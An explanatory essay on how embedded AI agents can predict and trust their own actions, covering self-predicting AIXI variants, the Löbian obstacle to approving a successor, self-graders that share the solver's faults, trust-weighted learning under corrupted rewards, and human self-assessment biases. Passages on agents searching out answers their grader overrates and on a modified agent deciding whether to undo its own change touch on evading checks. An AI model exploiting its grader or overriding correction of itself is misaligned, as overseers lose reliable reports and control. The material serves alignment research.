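An agent with a reflective oracle can include hypotheses about agents as powerful as itself, so its list of hypotheses can contain its own policy. If it does, the agent's predictions of its own actions converge to the truth, as do its predictions of percepts. Meulemans and colleagues offer an alternative to the oracle, a universal predictor whose hypotheses can contain programs that use that same predictor.

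These models assume unlimited computing power. An agent in them can doubt whether it will carry out its current plan, but it has no reason to doubt the calculation that produced the plan, unlike a pilot whose reasoning a lack of oxygen may impair.

### One set of beliefs or two

Wyeth combines the joint mixture with a reflective oracle and one-step planning. He calls the result self-reflective AIXI, and it chooses

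$$\pi_S(h)\in\arg\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_\xi\Big[\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma_i r_i\ \Big|\ h,a\Big]$$

where γ discounts later rewards. The agent supposes that it takes action *a* after history *h*, and asks its single mixture ξ what will follow, including what it will do itself.

Corrupted actions need no special treatment here, because any change radiation makes to what the robot does is one more pattern in the record. Wyeth shows that if corruption always leaves every action some fixed chance of occurring, the agent's estimates of each action's value approach the true values, and its choices become nearly optimal. If radiation always swaps "left" and "right", hardened AIXI learns to command "right" when it wants to go left, while self-reflective AIXI selects "left", because its actions are the results after corruption. The theory doesn't specify how to bring those results about. Wyeth finds this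 acceptable because a decision theory is meant to identify which action an agent wants if it has control.

Wyeth argues that, with reflective oracles, using a single joint mixture makes surprisingly little difference. The joint mixture includes, as one hypothesis, the agent and environment that Self-AIXI's separate beliefs describe. Self-AIXI's lists of hypotheses also include the policy and environment that the joint mixture implies. Each agent therefore gives every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. As a result, Self-AIXI can approximately learn that it is part of its world, and self-reflective AIXI can learn that it is separate from its world.

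But a fixed fraction can still matter a good deal at the start. Meulemans and colleagues measure an agent's total error by comparing the probability it gave the record with the probability someone who knew the truth would have given it, and taking the natural logarithm of the ratio. Suppose an agent with joint beliefs gives 1% credence to a world where it meets a copy of itself. An agent with separate beliefs might give 1% to its policy in that world and 1% to the environment, and so only 0.01% to the two together. Its total error could then be as high as 9.2, compared with 4.6 for the agent with joint beliefs. These are only upper limits, and an agent with joint beliefs may learn more slowly where agents turn out to be unlike each other. But its predictions are never worse on average across all the worlds it considers possible, weighted by its own credences.

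Joint beliefs also change what the agent chooses. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each earn 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other earns nothing. Defecting always pays a player 1 more, whatever the other does. But if an agent is more than 50% sure that the other player is an exact copy of itself, its own cooperation is such good evidence that the other will cooperate that it expects to earn more by cooperating. In an example from Meulemans and colleagues, two identical agents don't know that they are identical and care only about the current round. If each starts with 10% credence that the other is a copy, both defect at first. Each round in which they act alike makes a copy more plausible. Once their record would have had less than a 1 in 9 chance of coming from an independent player, both cooperate from then on. (If the agents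 think an independent player is quite likely to defect forever, they may never reach this point.)

An agent that treats its own actions as evidence may avoid a useful action because of what the action would seem to reveal. The robot might refuse to circle back for a dropped tool because circling is a sign of radiation. A robot with better hypotheses would know that healthy robots also circle back for things they drop, so it wouldn't take circling for that reason as a sign of radiation. The quality of the robot's self-model therefore affects its choices as well as its forecasts.

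An agent also runs a technical risk if it becomes too sure what it will do. If it read its own source code and became certain that it would turn left, it couldn't sensibly ask what would happen if it turned right, because it would consider turning right impossible. Wyeth points out that his agent never gives any finite history a probability of exactly zero, so the question always has an answer. What happens as the probability gets very close to zero is an open problem.

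### Sink or swim

The second condition in Catt and colleagues' proof concerns actions that the agent doesn't take. Wyeth explains what can go wrong with an example from a researcher who writes as Diffractor. An agent wants to get from one island to another and is an excellent swimmer. It would much rather stay where it is than drown. If it jumps into the water, it can either swim across or choose to sink.

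Suppose staying is worth 0.5, crossing 1 and drowning 0. AIXI reasons that once it is in the water, it will choose to swim, because crossing is worth more than drowning. It therefore values jumping at 1, and jumps.

Self-AIXI has to forecast what it will do in the water. If it gives itself a probability *p* of swimming, jumping is worth

$$p\times1+(1-p)\times0=p$$

so it jumps only if *p* is more than 0.5. If *p* is 0.4, it stays. This is a mistake, because in the water it would compare 1 with 0 and swim. But by staying on the island it never gets a record of swimming, so nothing corrects its estimate.

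This agent resembles the one that gives up after bad luck, but it needn't have failed at anything. It lacks self-trust, though it doesn't doubt its competence as a swimmer.

An agent that values information can still refuse to jump. Suppose it expects a hundred chances to cross and thinks that one successful swim would prove it always swims. Staying every time is worth 50. Jumping is worth only 0.4 × 100, or 40, because there is a 60% chance that the agent drowns on the first attempt and earns nothing. Any Bayesian agent may refuse to explore if it fears a trap it can't escape, and this agent refuses because it fears what it will itself do after jumping.

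Catt and colleagues rule such cases out by assumption. An agent may expect to earn less by behaving as it predicts it will than it could by behaving perfectly. They assume, roughly, that this shortfall would be at most slightly larger after any action the agent could take next than after the one it actually takes. If a reward is worth 90% as much when it comes one step later, "slightly" means less than 11%. The agent on the island breaks this condition because it expects no shortfall after staying but would expect a shortfall of 0.6 after jumping. Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI meets the condition except in exotic cases. Wyeth objects that the condition essentially assumes the conclusion, because it amounts to the agent knowing, without ever having jumped, that it will swim.

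Meulemans and colleagues describe the same weakness in agents that don't model themselves. An agent may believe so firmly that any departure from its usual behaviour would be a catastrophe that it never tries one, and so never gets evidence against the belief. Its predictions can be correct for every action it takes and still be badly wrong about the others. An agent that occasionally fell into the water by accident would find out that it can swim, which is why Wyeth's convergence result needs corruption to give every action some chance of being taken.

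### Trusting oneself without being certain

The robot and the swimmer require opposite assumptions. The table compares AIXI with two self-predicting agents, one initially 40% confident that it will do as it plans and the other 90% confident.

| Agent | Radioactive room | Sink or swim |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Keeps returning and averages 0.2 | Jumps and earns 1 |
| Self-predicting, 40% confident | Never enters and earns 0.6 | Stays and earns 0.5 |
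| Self-predicting, 90% confident | Enters, learns to stay out, then earns 0.6 | Jumps and earns 1 |

AIXI assumes that it will act as planned, and no experience can change that assumption. This is correct in the water example but wrong in the room example. The agent with 40% confidence is right about the room by luck, since it would also have stayed out of a safe room. An agent with high confidence that can still fall does best in both examples. But if the water really did make it freeze, it would drown the first time, before it could learn anything.

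The agent also needs to avoid losing confidence in its actions everywhere because it failed in one place. Suppose it starts with 95% credence in "I always do what I plan", 4% in "I do what I plan, except in radioactive rooms, where I fail 80% of the time", and 1% in "I do what I plan half the time, wherever I am". Then it enters a radioactive room and fails once. This rules out the first hypothesis and raises the second to 86% and the third to 14%.

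The agent now gives itself a 24% chance of acting as planned in the room, so it will stay out. It gives itself a 93% chance in the water, so it will still jump, provided that jumping isn't evidence about which hypothesis is true. The single failure ruled out the hypothesis the agent had thought most likely, but it hardly changed the agent's trust in itself elsewhere, because the agent already had a hypothesis that confined the failure to the room. Without that hypothesis, its estimate would have fallen to 50% everywhere, and it would have had no reason to prefer jumping to staying.

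### A theorem with a gap

Wyeth tried to prove that enough self-trust leads to nearly optimal behaviour. Suppose the true environment ψ is deterministic and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The theorem says that for any shortfall ε, however small, there is some δ such that

$$\xi\ \ge\ (1-\delta)\,\psi^{\pi_S}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad V_\psi^{\pi_S}\ \ge\ V_\psi^{*}-\varepsilon$$

The left side means that the agent gives at least 1 − δ of its credence to the hypothesis that the environment is ψ and the agent always takes the action that looks best for the present step. The right side means that the value of the agent's policy is within ε of the best possible. The agent only has to be nearly sure that it will keep choosing one step at a time, as it does now. It doesn't have to assume that it behaves optimally.

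The idea is simplest when the agent is entirely sure what it will do later. It then predicts its later actions correctly, so at each step it picks the best action given what it will actually do next. If this holds in every situation, including those the agent never reaches, its whole policy is optimal, because the last decision is the best available, the one before it is the best given the last, and so on back to the start.

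Wyeth then tries to show that a small doubt makes the agent undervalue actions only slightly. Doubt of size δ can lower the estimated value of an action by at most δ at each step. If rewards after 50 steps make up less than 1% of the total and δ is 0.001, the agent should undervalue an action by at most 0.01 + 50 × 0.001, or 0.06.

He later added a note that the proof is broken. The step that adds up the effects of doubt requires good estimates for every action the agent considers, but the agent's estimates can be much too low for actions it wouldn't take.

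Sink or swim shows how this might happen. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that it always takes the action that looks best, and staying looks best. This hypothesis implies that it will stay. To evaluate jumping, the agent has to suppose that it jumps, which rules the hypothesis out. It must then predict what happens next using only the hypotheses that share the remaining 1% of its credence. If most of that 1% is on hypotheses in which an agent that jumps is malfunctioning and will sink, jumping looks terrible, so the agent stays. It predicted its own action correctly, but it earns 0.5 when it could have earned 1.

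If jumping had looked best from the start, the favourite hypothesis would have predicted jumping, remained consistent with the jump, and then predicted swimming. Either view of itself is accurate once the agent adopts it, as with the two accurate estimates available to an agent whose success depends on its confidence. Wyeth thought a specially chosen "cooperative" reflective oracle might repair the proof, but he doubted that the theorem was true as stated.

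He also asks whether strong self-trust would last. In a deterministic environment that the agent has described correctly, percepts never count against the trusted hypothesis. The agent's own actions can, if two of them look equally good and it picks one at random. The trusted hypothesis gives each a 50% chance, so a rival that happens to predict the choice doubles its credence relative to the trusted hypothesis. A single rival holding the other 1% would overtake the trusted hypothesis if it predicted seven such choices correctly, which has a 1 in 128 chance of happening. This can't happen if there is always exactly one best action.

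### Learning what one controls

People seem to acquire self-trust gradually and with exceptions. A young adult who regularly plans weeks ahead knows that she usually does what she has planned, but that she sometimes doesn't, particularly when she is drunk or short of sleep. She can often predict these lapses and plan around them. If she expects to make bad decisions about driving after a party, she can leave her car at home. AIXI would take the car, because its planning assumes that it will still decide well after the party.

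An agent with enough self-trust can treat a long series of steps as one action. When she decides to make soup, she doesn't need to forecast separately whether she will chop the onions and boil the water. But she would be wrong to reason as if the whole series were certain. Suppose a fire interrupts her cooking one time in a thousand. If she took it as given that she will finish the soup, she would have to conclude that there will be no fire, but planning to cook doesn't prevent fires. She can instead predict how she will respond to events, such as by dropping the onions if the kitchen starts to burn. One-step planning avoids the error because she takes only her present action as given.

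The same kind of learning may explain how an agent knows which events are its actions. In the philosopher Daniel Herrmann's account of control, which he calls desirability tracking, an agent controls something roughly to the extent that it tends to turn out the way the agent finds most desirable. A baby doesn't start out knowing that its hand is part of its body and the lamp isn't. It could learn this because the hand usually goes where the baby wants.

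Getting what it wants is good evidence that an agent controls the outcome only if its preferences vary. Someone who wants the sun to rise every morning gets her wish every time without controlling the sun. But if a robot sometimes wants its arm on the left and sometimes on the right, and the arm is where the robot wants it 99 times out of 100, coincidence is not a plausible explanation.

On this account, control comes in degrees and depends on the circumstances. The robot's arm might do what the robot prefers 99% of the time in the corridor and 20% of the time in the radioactive room. The robot can estimate these success rates from its track record. AIXI, by contrast, assumes complete control everywhere over the actions its designer defined in advance. An agent that tracks desirability could discover that its arm is mostly outside its control in the radioactive room, and so is temporarily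 part of the environment.

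## Limits when the judge is the agent being judged

The cleaning robot can learn from its log that it loses control of its arm in radioactive rooms. But it keeps the log in its own memory, and the radiation that scrambles its commands can scramble the log too. An agent that judges itself has to use its own senses, memory and reasoning, and any of these may be faulty.

### When the record is wrong

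Suppose the robot uses a camera to record whether it has cleared each room. Dust on the lens makes it record 30% of its successes as failures, and shadows make it record 10% of its failures as successes. If its true competence is 0.7, its log will show a success rate of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 52%.

The robot can correct the log if it knows how often the camera misleads it. If *s* is the recorded success rate, *m* the share of successes it misses and *f* the share of failures it records as successes, its competence is

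$$c=\frac{s-f}{1-f-m}=\frac{0.52-0.1}{1-0.1-0.3}=0.7$$

*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (Wang et al., 2026) uses a correction of this kind to train programs on corrupted rewards. For the robot, dividing by 0.6 also makes chance errors in the estimate two-thirds larger, and if *f* and *m* add up to 1, the recordings carry no information. The robot also needs the error rates, which it could get, for example, by having a person inspect a sample of rooms. Without them, it can't tell whether it has a competence of 0.52 and a perfect camera or a competence of 0.7 and a dusty one.

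Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Trust Experience*, asked whether a program can detect bad feedback with no outside check, by watching how its own learning goes. They added a second process to a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO, which tries actions and strengthens those that bring reward. The addition, which they call Monitor-Trust-Regulator, works in three stages:

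1. The monitor measures how much the program's choices shift between updates, whether it keeps preferring the same action in a given situation, and how much its uncertainty fluctuates.
2. Every 1,000 steps, the trust estimator sorts recent experiences into a stable and an unstable group. The weight of each experience is the probability that it belongs to the stable group.
3. The regulator multiplies each learning update by this weight, so the program learns less from doubtful experiences without discarding them for good.

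The experiments mainly used a simulated running robot, with five training runs per method. One experiment replaced 30% of the rewards with random numbers, and another did this only when the robot was in certain states. The only comparison was with PPO on its own.

| Test | PPO | PPO with trust weights |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption everywhere, average score | 805 | 854 |
| Corruption everywhere, worst score | 383 | 634 |
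| Corruption in certain states, average score | 1,054 | 1,914 |

The 50-point gap in the first row could easily be due to chance, since the standard deviations were 137 and 103. Zhang and colleagues describe these figures as final scores in one place and as scores over the last ten evaluations in another. A simpler version, which monitored only how much the program's choices shifted, had a slightly lower average of 837, but its worst score was better, at 711.

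Corrupting rewards equally in every state is also a weak test, because it adds noise without changing which behaviour is best. If 30% of rewards are random in every state, the average reward for each action is 70% of the true one plus a constant. The gain was much larger when only certain states were corrupted, which can make those states look better or worse than they are.

In separate runs, Zhang and colleagues reversed every reward for the first 30% of training. The average weight fell during that time and recovered afterwards. When they instead added unbiased noise, the weight settled at a moderate to high level. But the method relies on bad feedback leaving traces in how the program learns, and consistent errors may leave none. If the camera always counts half-cleared rooms as cleared, the robot may steadily learn to half-clear rooms. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the method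 works against someone who adapts the deception to it.

Their last test is less convincing. They trained a network to recognize digits, and for the first 6,000 of 20,000 steps they labelled 3s as 8s and 5s as 6s. Its accuracy later recovered to about 98%. Its uncertainty dropped during the mislabelled phase and stayed low, which they take as a sign that its beliefs never recovered. But a network that is right 98% of the time should be fairly certain, and they report no comparison with a network trained on correct labels throughout. They also left the regulator switched off, so the test can't show whether it would have helped.

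Misleading feedback can affect any learner. Alexei's video game might show him the wrong score, for example, but nothing in the game can change what he remembers. An embedded agent can lose or alter its record without noticing. It can keep copies elsewhere, but it still has to read them with its own senses.

### A grader with the same fault

Suppose a program adds columns of numbers, but a bug in how it carries digits makes it get 30 of every 100 sums wrong. It checks each sum by doing it again. The bug produces the same wrong answers, so the program scores itself 100 out of 100. Starting from a Beta(1,1) prior, it estimates its competence at 101/102, or 99%, when the true figure is 70%. Doing each sum ten more times wouldn't expose the errors. If the 30 errors had been random slips, a second attempt would have caught nearly all of them.

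Self-checking can still be useful if the checker's faults differ enough from the solver's. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, prove that it improves results if the checker's errors stay within certain bounds. A simple case shows why there has to be a bound. Suppose a program gets an answer right with probability *c*, and keeps making fresh attempts until its checker accepts one. If the checker accepts a share *r* of right answers and a share *w* of wrong ones, the accepted answer is right with probability

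$$\frac{cr}{cr+(1-c)w}$$

The share of accepted answers that are right is higher than the program's competence, *c*, only if the checker accepts right answers at a higher rate, *r*, than wrong ones, *w*. With a competence of 0.7 and a checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, 91% of accepted answers are right. If the checker accepts 90% of the wrong ones too, the figure is 70%, the same as without checking. If it accepts every wrong answer, the figure drops to 68%. In all three cases the program's own record is flawless, because it stops only when its checker approves.

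Searching harder for an answer that the grader scores highly can make errors more likely. Suppose one answer in 20 contains an error that makes the grader score it above any answer without the error. An agent that submits its first answer will submit one with this error 5% of the time. If it writes ten answers and submits the one with the highest score, this rises to 40%, and with 50 answers, to 92%. Demski and Garrabrant raise the same worry about an agent that searches for a plan that looks good according to its own beliefs, because those beliefs may not reveal the plan's problems.

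The best remedy is to have someone else check a random sample. If a person with no carrying bug checks ten of the program's sums, she has only a 3% chance of finding no error. She doesn't need to be better at sums than the program, as long as she makes different mistakes. If she also gets 30% wrong, and they rarely make the same mistake, she and the program will disagree about half the time, while two reliable adders would almost never disagree.

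This problem affects any learner that marks its own work. It's particularly hard for an embedded agent to avoid, because its judgement and actions depend on the same parts. Alexei doesn't have this problem, because the game scores him and his reasoning is flawless.

### Why proof can't replace the record

An agent that can't rely on its grader might hope to do without one by *proving* that its reasoning is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 stands in the way. If □*P* means "*P* is provable", the theorem is

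$$\Box(\Box P\to P)\to\Box P$$

If a system of proof can prove the statement "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", it can already prove *P*. To prove that it is sound, the system would have to prove this statement for every *P*, including "0 = 1". It could then also prove that 0 = 1, so no consistent system of this kind can prove its own soundness.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, show how this blocks an agent that wants to approve its own successor. Their agent has a safe default action, such as doing nothing. A clever component that it doesn't fully trust suggests alternatives, and the agent accepts one only with a proof that it's at least as good as the default. Suppose the suggestion is a small rewrite that leaves the agent's successor with the same design and an equally good default. The natural argument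 for accepting it is:

1. The successor will take either its default action or one that it has proved to be at least as good.
2. Whatever the successor proves is true.
3. So the successor will do at least as well as its default.

If the successor uses the same rules of proof, the second step requires the agent to prove its own rules sound. By Löb's theorem, it can prove them sound for claims such as "this action is at least as good as the default" only if it can already prove such claims for every action, however terrible. The agent therefore can't approve even a rewrite that leaves its reasoning unchanged. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle.

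An agent that simply assumes the second step fails in a different way. In what Fallenstein and Soares call the procrastination paradox, an agent wants someone to press a button at some point but doesn't mind when. It reasons that if it waits, its next self will either press the button or have a sound argument that the button will get pressed later anyway. So it waits. Its next self reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. A probabilistic system designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle turned out to have almost the same problem.

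A track record can help here. Suppose an agent values pressing the button now at 1 and pressing it at any later time at 1.1. It starts with 1% credence that it always postpones. The other 99% is on its pressing at each step with some fixed chance, spread evenly over the possible values of that chance. At first, waiting is worth more than pressing. But nine postponements in a row are ten times as probable if the agent always postpones as if it doesn't, so they raise its credence that it always postpones to 9.2%. Waiting is now worth slightly less than 1, so the agent presses the button.

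Logicians have found partial ways around the obstacle. An agent can use a stronger proof system than its successor, because a stronger system can prove a weaker one sound. But each rewrite uses up one level of strength, so an agent that starts seven levels up can rewrite itself only seven times. Fallenstein and Soares prefer an endless series of systems in which each can trust the next, though only for limited claims such as "the AI won't destroy the world before time *t*". *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the second agent think but not act, which in a self-modifying machine could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, argues that progress in verification and language models makes it worth requiring a proof for every self-modification. Such a proof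 could show, for example, that a rewrite never deletes the log, without showing that the new version is right about everything.

Even when an agent proves something about the outside world, the proof depends on what the agent has observed and remembered. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that the agent has to assume how reliable its observations and memory are, and concludes that such proofs are no more reliable than statistics.

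An agent can use a track record to assess its successor without proving the successor sound. If the successor completes 300 varied test tasks without a failure, the agent has good evidence that it fails less than 1% of the time on such tasks, since a 1% failure rate would produce a clean record only one time in 20. But the agent would need about three million clean tests to show in the same way that the successor fails less than once in a million tasks. The record is also weak evidence about tasks unlike the tests, and it's a poor way to learn about a failure that nobody would survive.

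*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches proofs that certain probabilistic agents have no reason to modify themselves. Löb's theorem doesn't apply to such agents, but the proofs need strong assumptions. In the most realistic version, the agent must know how valuable its later choice will be without knowing what the choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. A player's record in similar positions could give her a rough idea. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a working note, shows that any error in this estimate carries over to the conclusion without growing, so an agent that learned to estimate well could come close to justified trust in itself.

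Alexei, the agent in "Embedded Agency" who stands outside his environment, never faces the Löbian obstacle because he never has to reason about his own reasoning. An embedded agent's later self is part of the agent's world, so the agent has to find reasons to trust that later self.

### When the agent changes

Suppose a program succeeds at 90 of 100 tasks, its designers rewrite it, and the new version succeeds at two of its first ten. With a Beta(1,1) prior, the new version would estimate its success rate at 83% if it counted the old record in full, and at 25% if it ignored the old record. If it counted each old outcome as a tenth of a new one, it would get 12/22, or 55%. The right discount depends on how much the two versions have in common. If the old version still exists, the designers can test this by running both on the same tasks.

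Fatigue and practice gradually change an agent's competence, so it has to keep revising its estimate. Zhang and colleagues varied how often their program re-estimated its trust weights. Re-estimating too often made the weights follow random fluctuations, and re-estimating too rarely made them lag behind changes in how reliable the rewards were, so an intermediate interval worked best.

Redesigning an agent can also change how it judges its own work. If the new version marks itself more leniently, its recorded success rate could rise from 70% to 85% while its competence falls. To compare the two versions fairly, someone has to mark both by the same standard.

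An agent also has to decide how far to rely on the opinions it will hold after it changes. A person who expects to be tired can't simply defer to her later beliefs, as a logical inductor can. Briggs (2009) shows that an agent nearly certain it will update correctly should defer almost completely to its later opinion. The more it expects to update badly, the further it may have to depart from that opinion.

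A successor that is better than the agent raises a different difficulty, because the agent can't predict what it will do. *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its makers couldn't predict its moves, but they knew how it searched for them, so they had good reason to believe its moves were aimed at winning. Demski and Garrabrant compare this trust to planning a drive through a new city without planning every step.

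Deep Blue's makers could judge it by its results, since anyone who knows the rules can see who won a game of chess. In other fields, a weaker agent may not recognize a stronger one's successes. Suppose a junior doctor is right about 70% of patients and a specialist about 95%. If the junior doctor marks the specialist's diagnoses by whether they match her own, and the two err independently, the specialist will score about 67%, while she would score herself 100%. To judge the specialist properly, she has to wait for the test results or see how the patients do.

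Demski and colleagues point out that an agent can't learn from experience how good a permanent self-modification is, because it never sees all the consequences. It can only try the change for a while and keep a way to undo it. Even then, the modified agent may be the one that decides whether to undo it.

Any learner's old results can go out of date if its world changes. If someone swapped the game, Alexei would have to start again, but he would still be the same player and would judge his play by the same standards.

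### The cost of checking

Self-monitoring uses time and computing power that the agent could have spent on the task. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, it added about 4.2% to training time, which seems a small increase if the gains are real. Other checks take much more time. Suppose each attempt takes ten minutes and each check takes one. In 110 minutes, the agent can make eleven unchecked attempts or ten checked ones. If it succeeds 70% of the time without checks, checking has to raise its success rate to 77% to produce the same number of successes. If a check took as long as an attempt, as redoing a sum does, the agent could make only half as many attempts, and even a perfect success rate would leave it with fewer successes than before. Checking might still be worthwhile if a wrong answer did more harm than no answer.

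An agent that only wants to know its competence can avoid most of this checking by sampling its attempts at random. If its competence is 0.7 and it checks 20 out of 200 attempts, its estimate will typically be off by about ten percentage points. Checking all 200 would reduce the typical error to about three points but require ten times as many checks.

The checks themselves may need checking, and an agent with limited computing power can't continue this forever. Every real agent has to choose between working and checking its work, unlike AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power.

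## How people and language models respond to their own failures

An agent that checks only some of its attempts has to judge the rest without knowing how they turned out. Rouault, Dayan and Fleming (2019), in *Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence*, studied how people do this. Volunteers looked briefly at two boxes of dots and said which held more. Each block of trials mixed two versions of the task, marked by different colours. Each version was either easy or difficult, and either gave feedback after every answer or gave none. At the end of the block, the volunteers picked the version they thought they had done better on, and their bonus depended on their performance on it.

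In the first experiment, 29 people made 12 attempts at each version. They got 85% of the easy answers right and 67% of the difficult ones, with or without feedback, but they picked versions with feedback much more often. When they had to choose between a difficult version with feedback and an easy one without, they picked the difficult one about 64% of the time. Misjudging their own ability led them to choose badly, because the easy version would have earned them a bigger bonus.

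People could still rank their performances without feedback. They picked the easy version over the difficult one about 66% of the time when both gave feedback and 64% when neither did. Rouault and colleagues describe people as underestimating themselves without feedback, but this means their estimates were lower than with feedback, not necessarily lower than their actual performance.

Rouault and colleagues doubt that people favor tasks with feedback just because they prefer to bet on a task they know more about. In their later experiments, people strongly preferred feedback when choosing between two easy versions of a task but only slightly when choosing between two difficult ones, although the feedback was equally informative in both cases. In the first experiment, people also rated their own ability lower when they had no feedback.

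### Confidence as a substitute for feedback

The second experiment, with 29 new people, varied the number of attempts at each version from two to ten. More attempts made people better at telling the easy version from the difficult one when both versions gave feedback, but made no detectable difference when neither did.

In the third experiment, 46 people rated their confidence after each answer that got no feedback. Their confidence averaged 0.80 when they were right and 0.72 when they were wrong. The difference in average confidence between two versions predicted which one they picked, and adding their actual accuracy did not detectably improve the prediction. People whose confidence separated right answers from wrong ones more sharply were also more likely to pick the easy version.

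Rouault and colleagues propose a model in which people use their confidence in place of missing feedback. In a Beta count, a person who is 80% sure of an answer could add 0.8 to her successes and 0.2 to her failures. Her failures would then lower her estimate of her ability only to the extent that she was less confident in her wrong answers. With the averages above, someone who is right 76% of the time would have an average confidence of 0.78. If her accuracy fell to 50% and her confidence in right and wrong answers stayed the same, the average would fall only to 0.76, so she might hardly notice that she was failing far more often.

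The model also predicts that people rate themselves higher when they get feedback, but the volunteers favoured tasks with feedback more than the model predicts.

### Bad news about one's own ability

*Negativity-bias in forming beliefs about own abilities* (Müller-Pinzler, Czekalla and colleagues, 2019) tested whether good or bad feedback changes people's beliefs about themselves more. Volunteers estimated things like the heights of houses and the weights of animals. Before each question, they predicted how well they would do compared with 350 students who had supposedly taken the test earlier, and earned up to 6 cents for an accurate prediction. They then saw a score, such as "better than 96%", which the researchers had made up. The scores averaged about 35 for one kind of question and 65 for the other, regardless of how people answered.

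The researchers fitted a simple learning rule to the predictions:

$$E_{t+1}=E_t+\alpha\,(F_t-E_t)$$

Here *E* is the score a person expects, *F* is the score she gets, and α, the learning rate, is the share of the gap between *E* and *F* that she closes. The rule fitted best with separate learning rates for scores worse than expected and scores better than expected. The analyses covered 23, 59 and 29 people in three experiments.

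| Experiment | Rate after worse scores | Rate after better scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1: taking turns with another person | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 2: alone | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 2: with the experimenter watching | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 3: taking turns, with predictions visible to the other person | 0.15 | 0.09 |

Bad news had more effect than good news in every group. The gap in the first experiment could be due to chance, but the evidence from the other two is much stronger. When people predicted another person's scores, they learned about equally from good and bad news.

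The difference in learning rates can leave a person permanently too pessimistic. With the rates from the third experiment, a score 20 points below expectation lowers the next prediction by 3 points, but a score 20 points above raises it by only 1.8. If half of a person's scores are 16 points above their true average and half are 16 points below, their predictions will settle about 4 points below that average. More scores won't correct this, because the learning rates never shrink.

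People with lower self-esteem gave more weight to bad news, with a correlation of 0.44. Socially anxious people did too, but only when they thought someone was watching.

Other studies have found the opposite bias when people learn about their intelligence or their risk of disease. Müller-Pinzler and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention to bad news when they think they can do something about it. Their volunteers believed they could improve from one question to the next, whereas nobody can change their intelligence during an experiment. The researchers call this explanation speculative because they didn't measure anyone's wish to improve. They also point out that people may simply care less about guessing an animal's weight than about being intelligent.

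### Blaming chance for a missed mole

The volunteers in that study had no reason to think their scores were random, but those in *Blaming luck, claiming skill* (Okamoto, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) could blame luck. Sixty-six people tapped cartoon moles on a tablet, with 800 milliseconds to hit each one. In some periods, a tap succeeded if it landed close enough to the mole's centre. In others, the result was random. The rule switched without warning, after 28 taps on average. After each result, people said whether they thought it depended on skill or chance, and how confident they were.

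They judged this correctly 65% of the time on average. The main analysis excluded people who did no better than chance or never varied their confidence, which left 51. Those 51 said "skill" more often after a success than after a failure.

It would have been reasonable for people to believe in skill slightly more after a success than after a failure. Taps succeeded 56% of the time in the skill periods and 50% in the random ones, so someone who started at even odds should have put the probability of being in a skill period at 53% after one success and 47% after one failure. People also had some idea of where they had tapped, so they could treat a failure as evidence of chance if the tap was well placed, or as what the skill rule predicts if it was badly placed.

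Okamoto and colleagues built a model in which a person expects success whenever her tap lands within some distance of the centre. She treats each result that contradicts her expectation as evidence of chance, and gradually gives less weight to older evidence. In the fitted model, people expected success within a distance that was on average almost twice the true one.

Overestimating one's own ability is enough to make someone blame luck for a failure. If taps succeed within 1 centimetre of the centre but a player thinks the limit is 2 centimetres, she will expect a tap 1.5 centimetres away to succeed in a period when skill determines the outcome. When it fails, she will count the failure as evidence of chance, which is reasonable given what she believes about her tapping. The theory of attribution predicts the same of an agent that is too sure of its ability.

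The model also gave successes and failures different weights. Okamoto and colleagues compared versions of it using the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters and is lower for better models. Forcing people's limit to equal the true one raised the score by about 62 points. Making either of the two weights equal for successes and failures raised it by 19 or 38, so the inflated limit seems to matter most. But we can't tell from the fit whether a player thinks the target is twice as big as it is or thinks her taps land twice as close to the centre as they do.

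People were also less able to tell their right judgements from their wrong ones after failures in the skill periods. They were too confident when they blamed chance for failures that were their own.

### Two biases in the same players

Zamfir and Dayan (2022), in *Interactions between attributions and beliefs at trial-by-trial level*, found that the same people had a bias towards taking credit and a bias towards bad news. Healthy online volunteers steered a square through a maze against the clock. The maze kept rotating, which changed the direction each arrow key moved the square. The game adjusted its difficulty so that people won about half the time. After every second maze, they attributed the result to their ability, the maze, the rotations or luck, and then rated their skill.

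People gave their ability more credit for wins than blame for losses. Those who rated their skill more highly at a given moment took more credit for the next win and less blame for the next loss. Results they attributed to their ability also changed their skill ratings more than results they attributed to something else.

Yet people learned faster from losses than from wins, especially when they attributed the result to their ability. The two biases can roughly cancel. Take a player who attributes 60% of her wins and 40% of her losses to her ability. Her learning rate is 0.10 for wins she credits to herself, 0.15 for losses she blames on herself, and 0.02 for everything else. Her average learning rate is then

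$$0.6\times0.10+0.4\times0.02=0.068$$

for wins, and

$$0.4\times0.15+0.6\times0.02=0.072$$

for losses. She makes excuses for most of her losses but learns a lot from the rest. Zamfir and Dayan suggest that this combination may help people learn from mistakes while keeping a positive view of themselves.

A wish to protect one's self-image can't easily explain all of this. A week later, the volunteers watched mirror-image recordings of their own games, believing they were watching another player. They gave this "other player" an even more flattering split of credit and blame than they had given themselves, though they had no obvious reason to protect a stranger's image. They might have assumed that players are competent. But everyone played first and watched later, so practice or the passage of time could also have affected their answers.

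The experiment had no independent measure of skill, so it can't show whether people rated themselves too high or too low.

### From a losing streak to a low opinion

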